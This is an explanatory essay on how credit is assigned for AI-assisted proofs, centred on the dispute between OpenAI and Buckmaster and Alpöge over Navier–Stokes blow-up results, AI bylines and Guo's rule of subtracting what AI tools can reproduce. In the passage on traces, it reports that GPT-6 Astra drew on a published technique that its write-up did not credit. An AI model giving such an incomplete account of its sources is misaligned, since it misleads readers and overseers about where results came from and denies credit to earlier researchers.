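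The official statement of the prize problem allows a smooth force, but most experts leave the force out when they write the equations. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* pointed out that some might therefore say OpenAI had used a loophole. Tao wrote that month, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, that it should be possible to do without the force. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge did so for Navier–Stokes, with a lot of help from AI, and with Matei Coiculescu they gave their own unforced proof for Euler, as Tao reported on his blog. Blow-up without a force is the stronger result, because a force of zero is smooth and so also meets the official terms. OpenAI was therefore first to meet those terms, but Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to settle the version most experts had in mind.

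### The method that both teams used

Neither team invented the approach it used for the forced equations. It came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The Navier–Stokes equations say that

$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u-\nu\Delta u+\nabla p=f$$

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* the outside force. (A second equation says that the fluid cannot be compressed.) Normally the force is given and the problem is to find the flow. But a mathematician can also work backwards by choosing a flow that blows up, putting it into the left-hand side and calling the result *f*. The equation then holds automatically, as *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, OpenAI's paper, explains. The catch is that the force usually becomes infinite as well, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

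Two simpler equations show how a solution can become infinite without an infinite force. In $x'=-x+f$, the solution $x=1/(1-t)$ becomes infinite at $t=1$, but it requires the force $f=1/(1-t)^2+1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite too. In $x'=x^2+f$, the same $x$ requires no force, because $x'$ and $x^2$ both equal $1/(1-t)^2$. For a fluid, the task is to design a flow whose infinite terms cancel in a similar way.

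Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit for the method, whoever has priority for the theorems. They added together an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow on its own. By 2023 they had proved that a version of the Euler equations blows up, but the combined force was rough and still had to be made smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

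### Whether OpenAI used the pair's work

Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else working on the forced equations, and OpenAI had started within days of hearing a rumour. He had also been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that he wants an independent investigation, though he says he is not accusing anyone.

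OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force, and let them read a stored copy of the internet. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way from the pair. The model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

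That similarity is weak evidence of copying, because the force is in the official question and the method was in published papers. The unforced Euler proof also counts in OpenAI's favour, since the pair had no such result to copy in September. The timing shows that the rumour mattered, and OpenAI admits this. A rumour that a problem has been solved is a hint in Gowers's sense, because people learn from it that the problem is within reach. For a company that can start thousands of agents the same day, that may be more useful than a technical suggestion. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone's agents to find it. So by both sides' accounts, Buckmaster and Alpöge helped bring about OpenAI's result, even if no agent saw any of their work.

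OpenAI's denials about training are harder to assess because they changed. On 8 September the company said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the next evening OpenAI told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training". Those two months began in early July, so the second statement covers the August breakthrough but not drafts from earlier in the year or anything Alpöge typed.

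Buckmaster (2026), in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, publicly questioned OpenAI's sentence about training the model since 28 August, 13 days after the pair's Euler proof. A model trained from that date could in principle have learned from the August sessions, but the date doesn't make this likely, and OpenAI later denied it outright.

### Which records could settle what

The dispute is really several disputes, and each needs a different record.

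| Disputed point | Record that could settle it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| When each team had each theorem | dated drafts and Lean logs | very little |
| What OpenAI had heard by 1 September | its internal messages | anything people said aloud |
| Whether staff steered the agents towards forcing | every prompt with its date, including those written by Codex | why staff chose those prompts |
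| Whether agents read the pair's drafts during the search | full transcripts, with every file and page the agents opened | what the model had already learned in training |
| Whether the model learned from the drafts in training | the pair's account settings and OpenAI's training data logs | how much the drafts helped |
| What was said on the calls | a recording, if one exists | what each speaker meant |

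OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. Those would help with the steering question but wouldn't show whether OpenAI had trained on Buckmaster's sessions. The account settings may be the quickest place to start. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from enterprise customers, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out, and it is unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. If the terms ruled out training on his sessions, an investigator would only need to check that OpenAI had followed them. Otherwise, the investigator could search the training data, in confidence, for distinctive passages from the drafts.

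OpenAI's Noam Brown said nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he also said the company's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. That makes the full transcripts more valuable, because an outsider can't assume a monitor would have noticed a problem at the time.

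Researchers can protect their priority without showing anyone their work by publishing a cryptographic hash of a draft, a short string that practically no other file would produce. Anyone who sees the draft later can recompute the hash and confirm that the draft existed when the hash was published. This wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from joining the race, but it would let a team spend another month writing without risking its claim to have been first.

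### Sources that a model has absorbed

Failing to credit earlier work is a problem even when nobody is suspected of taking anything private. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood explains why the missing citations in the unit distance paper bothered her. Mathematicians have to cite whatever influenced them, so if a person had written that paper, readers would assume the author didn't know the earlier work and had found the ideas independently. Readers can't assume this about ChatGPT, which is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all the earlier work.

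In 2021 Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna published a way to build the kind of infinite tower that the proof uses. Victor Wang thinks the model's trace probably shows that it used their work. He asks whether they had imagined that an AI system might one day turn their papers into headline results, possibly with large financial consequences for somebody else.

The mathematics makes the model's debt to Hajir and his colleagues less clear than Wang suggests. Their theorem can make infinitely many primes split, while the model's paper uses a weaker form of their argument that handles only a limited number. With the full theorem, the model could have avoided one of the most delicate parts of its proof. It may have remembered only part of their method, or worked out the weaker form from older results.

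A trace can show that a model used a source, for example by recording that it opened a paper, copied a lemma and built on it. When GPT-6 Astra searched its code for the initials of a published technique, the log showed that it had drawn on work its write-up didn't credit. But a trace that mentions no source doesn't show that the model used none. Training adjusts a model's parameters without recording which document caused which change, so the model can use an idea without naming the paper it came from. The released trace may also be abridged, or one agent may have passed an idea from a paper to another without the reference.

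Finding the paper in the training data would show only that the model could have learned from it. To find out whether it did, a laboratory would have to retrain the model without the paper and check whether it still found the proof. That would be extremely expensive, and other papers in the training data might still describe the idea.

People have the same problem on a smaller scale. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász says that someone can forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover an idea from it. He compares this to a model trained on the conversation, but notes that OpenAI denies this happened with Navier–Stokes.

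The practical answer is to cite the closest earlier work even if no one can show that the model used it. An author can do this after the proof is finished by searching the literature for each main idea, without knowing how the model was trained. Alon and colleagues did it for the unit distance proof. OpenAI seems to have done it belatedly for Navier–Stokes. In the version of 8 September, OpenAI named neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa in its account of previous work. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society said in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the strategy was closely related to theirs and to Fan Zheng's, and gave their papers as references 6 to 8 in OpenAI's list. Those numbers belong to other works in the earlier version, so OpenAI had evidently revised the list.

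The omission is odd because OpenAI's other paper, *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, discusses several papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and notes that they also use one layer of swirling fluid to amplify a smaller one. Yet according to Scientific American, the Navier–Stokes proof is the one that followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, which built on those papers.

### Who signs and who answers

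OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. A company can take some responsibility for a paper by correcting or withdrawing it, and OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day of their release. But no named person vouches for the proof or for those manuscripts. Bubeck says that OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't meaningfully contribute to the mathematics, so perhaps nobody at the company could have answered a specialist's questions without consulting a model.

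The calls of 6 September show that authorship can depend on things other than who did the work. Buckmaster, who had not seen the proof, says OpenAI offered to let him write up its Navier–Stokes result alone, in a paper acknowledging that the company's model had solved the problem. Bubeck recalls a proposal to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite, and says he remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic, because it seemed wrong for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

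Buckmaster says Bubeck twice stated that he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Live Science takes this to mean authorship of the pair's own paper. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked for that. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if both men were talking about the Navier–Stokes paper. When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the wording and says he retracted it immediately.

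Rewriting a long machine-made proof takes real work and deserves a byline. But a reader who saw Buckmaster's name on this proof would naturally have assumed he had found the argument.

Anthropic took a different approach on 2 December, when it released a five-page paper signed by Claude. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) says that the release credits an internal Claude model with the paper and its Lean version, and that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

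This byline shows where the argument came from but not who is responsible for it. Journals refuse AI authors for that reason. A model can revise a paper, as Claude did in August when it rewrote its zeta function paper to make the proof clearer, but it can't decide to withdraw one. A new copy of Claude would also know nothing about the original search unless someone gave it the transcript. The researchers who confirmed the counterexample are the obvious people to take responsibility for it, so the paper would be better if it named them in that role.

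Anthropic did more to support the August byline. It published Claude's explanation of how it reached the result, along with detailed transcripts, so readers can look for human contributions. Humans did play some part, since Anthropic says Claude was sceptical at first and reached the result only after "some encouraging prompts".

Other papers have only human authors. Nine mathematicians signed the companion paper on unit distances, but its introduction attributes the theorem to an internal model at OpenAI. Tianle Liu, the sole author of the paper on Kac's walk, explained what Codex had done and took responsibility for the whole paper. The computer scientist Donald Knuth credited Claude in the title of his paper, "Claude's Cycles", according to *Donald Knuth Credits Claude Opus 4.6 With Solving a Math Problem*.

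A human byline with a clear statement of what the AI system did is the best of these arrangements, because readers know whom to ask and where the idea came from. But hiring committees and databases count bylines and rarely take the statements into account, so someone who writes up a model's theorem could easily get credit for discovering it.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

News reports divided the credit for the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis differently. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits Alpöge, "with AI's help", while Landymore's headline calls it "the AI proof".

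Alpöge's own account, in the note he released with the code, falls between the two. He had planned to work on the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. He says he set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might apply to the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. It suggested how long the chain of theta lifts should be and supplied technical knowledge of automorphic forms on larger groups, an area in which Alpöge says he has little mastery. He also expects that some of his own choices made the proof longer than necessary.

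Claude compiled the note's timeline, which begins on 6 October. Alpöge says he is more or less paraphrasing Claude's summary in the parts where Claude is the expert, and he warns that the result might make no sense. He also credits a competitor, OpenAI. One of its results used an argument that he recognised as similar to Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, and this helped him see that the problem might be solvable.

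Giving Claude so much of the credit leaves less for Alpöge, which makes his account more believable, but it also benefits his employer, which sells Claude. He wrote the note within days of finishing, and part of the history in it comes from Claude, whose contribution is in question. With the complete record of their conversations, a reader could check some of his claims, such as that the length of the chain first appeared in a message from Claude. It would be harder to tell whether Claude would have thought of it without the weeks of guidance that came before.

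Even with perfect records, it may be impossible to divide the credit into shares. Suppose Alpöge and Claude together had a 40% chance of finding the proof, Claude alone had 5% and Alpöge alone had 1%. Without Alpöge, the chance would have been 35 percentage points lower, and without Claude, 39 points lower. These add up to 74 points, but there are only 40 to share.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, gives each partner the average of what they add across all the orders in which the partners could have joined, so the shares add up to the total. Alpöge adds 1 point if he joins first and 35 if he joins second, so his share is 18. Claude adds 5 or 39, so its share is 22. Anthropic could estimate some of the inputs by rerunning Claude with and without Alpöge's suggestions, but nobody can now test what Alpöge would have done alone, because he already knows the proof.

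### Subtracting what AI can do

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University in Beijing, proposes a way to avoid this problem. Anyone judging a paper as a human contribution would subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did that part by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, the organisation of a theory or the acceptance of responsibility.

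A big advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to find out who used AI. Guo points out that readers can't reliably detect hidden use from the writing style. If routine calculations earn no credit whether a person or a model did them, authors gain nothing by hiding their use of a model.

Guo's standard changes with each new model. If a mathematician had disproved the unit distance conjecture by hand in 2025, the result would have been celebrated, but under Guo's rule most of the credit might have to be subtracted once a model that could do the same was in general use. Judging each paper by the tools available when it appeared would stop old work from losing credit, but two people who submitted the same argument a month apart, one just before a new model and one just after, would get different amounts. The rule also has to specify a budget and a success rate. It isn't clear whether a model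 that succeeds half the time, as OpenAI's did on unit distances, "can reproduce" the result.

Reproducing a known result is also much easier than finding it. A referee who pastes a lemma into a model and asks for a proof has already told the model that the lemma is probably true and worth proving, and working that out may have been the hard part. If the paper is in the model's training data, the test measures little more than memory. A fair test would give an older model only the original problem, as with the test of Sawin's hint, but then the referee couldn't use it to judge the lemmas one by one.

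The forcing method exposes another problem with Guo's rule of subtracting what a model can do. If a model can now produce a forced blow-up because it learned from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, the rule would remove their contribution from later evaluations of their work. They would lose credit because they published ideas that other people and their models could use. The rule works better for judging new papers that use known tools than for deciding who made a discovery possible.

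### Credit as payment for sharing

Juhász argues that mathematics should advance public knowledge, and that reserving problems for people would be like cancer researchers refusing a cure from AI because they value running the experiments themselves. He doesn't excuse OpenAI's alleged conduct, but he thinks people should separate competition from attribution and confidentiality. In his view, OpenAI was entitled to work on a famous problem after hearing a rumour, but using someone's private drafts or leaving out their papers would be wrong whoever reached the answer first.

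That distinction makes the missing citation a clearer fault than the race, but Juhász's goal also gives a reason to worry about the race. Live Science reports Tao's warning that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can set off a huge AI effort to finish their projects. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI laboratories for putting speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on understanding. Credit rewards people for sharing what they know before they have finished with it. Without that reward, the public may get some answers sooner but hear about fewer ideas.

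The September race got the pair's Euler proof to the public sooner, but it also meant the papers were rushed. Buckmaster apologised for their quality and called one of them "AI slop".

Disclosure by role asks for less agreement about values. Authors list the jobs that went into a result and say who or what did each one. Guo recommends something similar for AI tools, with separate entries for literature searches, counterexamples, proof repair, formalisation and drafting. Extended to people and earlier work, a disclosure for the forced Navier–Stokes result might look like this:

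| Role | Who or what |
|---|---|
| Developing the forcing method | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
| First smooth force for the Euler equations | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with Claude and Codex |
| Choosing the problem and moving agents to it | OpenAI's researchers, after hearing a rumour |
| Finding the proof | about 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model |
| Writing the Lean version | GPT-6 Astra |
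| Answering for errors | OpenAI, with no named person |

Buckmaster and Alpöge might object that the second entry makes their work look like an ingredient in OpenAI's proof, and OpenAI might object for the same reason. The list could state the disagreement. It would also show gaps, such as having no one to answer for errors. To make the entry for the proof more precise, OpenAI would have to go back to the original messages, because Codex merged the groups' results along the way.

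Disclosure depends on honest authors, and someone else must still decide how much each contribution counts. Fefferman and Buckmaster give the most credit to the people who developed the method. A committee that rewards only the finished theorem would have to choose between a company and its agents. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the $1 million prize.
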